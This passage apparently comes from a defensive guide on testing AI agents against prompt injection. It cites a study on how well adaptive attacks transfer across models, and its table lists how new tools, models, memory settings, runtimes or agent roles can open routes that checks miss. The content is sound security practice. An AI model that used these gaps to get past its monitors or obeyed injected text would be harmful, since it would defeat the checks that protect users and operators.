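An open cell is a reason to reject the quarantine until the operator closes or removes that route. An untested cell should count as open.

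A passed test applies only to the configuration tested. Zhang and colleagues ran the same decision code on three runtimes, and it could enforce more on some than on others. Changing the model also matters, because reusing old attacks could make the new model look safer than it is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, while attacks tuned on GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5 per cent of the time.

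| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or tool server | It opens a route that no check covers | Every form and operation on that route |
| New model | It tries other routes or obeys text that the old model ignored | Trials with the real model, including new adaptive attacks |
| New memory store or retrieval setting | Searches return flagged records, as mem0 did after one setting changed | All memory cells, late flags and restored backups |
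| New runtime or sandbox version | A check that used to block reads now only records them, or does not run | The whole matrix |
| New agent role, or a change in what agents save | An unfiltered agent reads the source, or a saved decision carries its influence forward | Tests across several agents and sessions |
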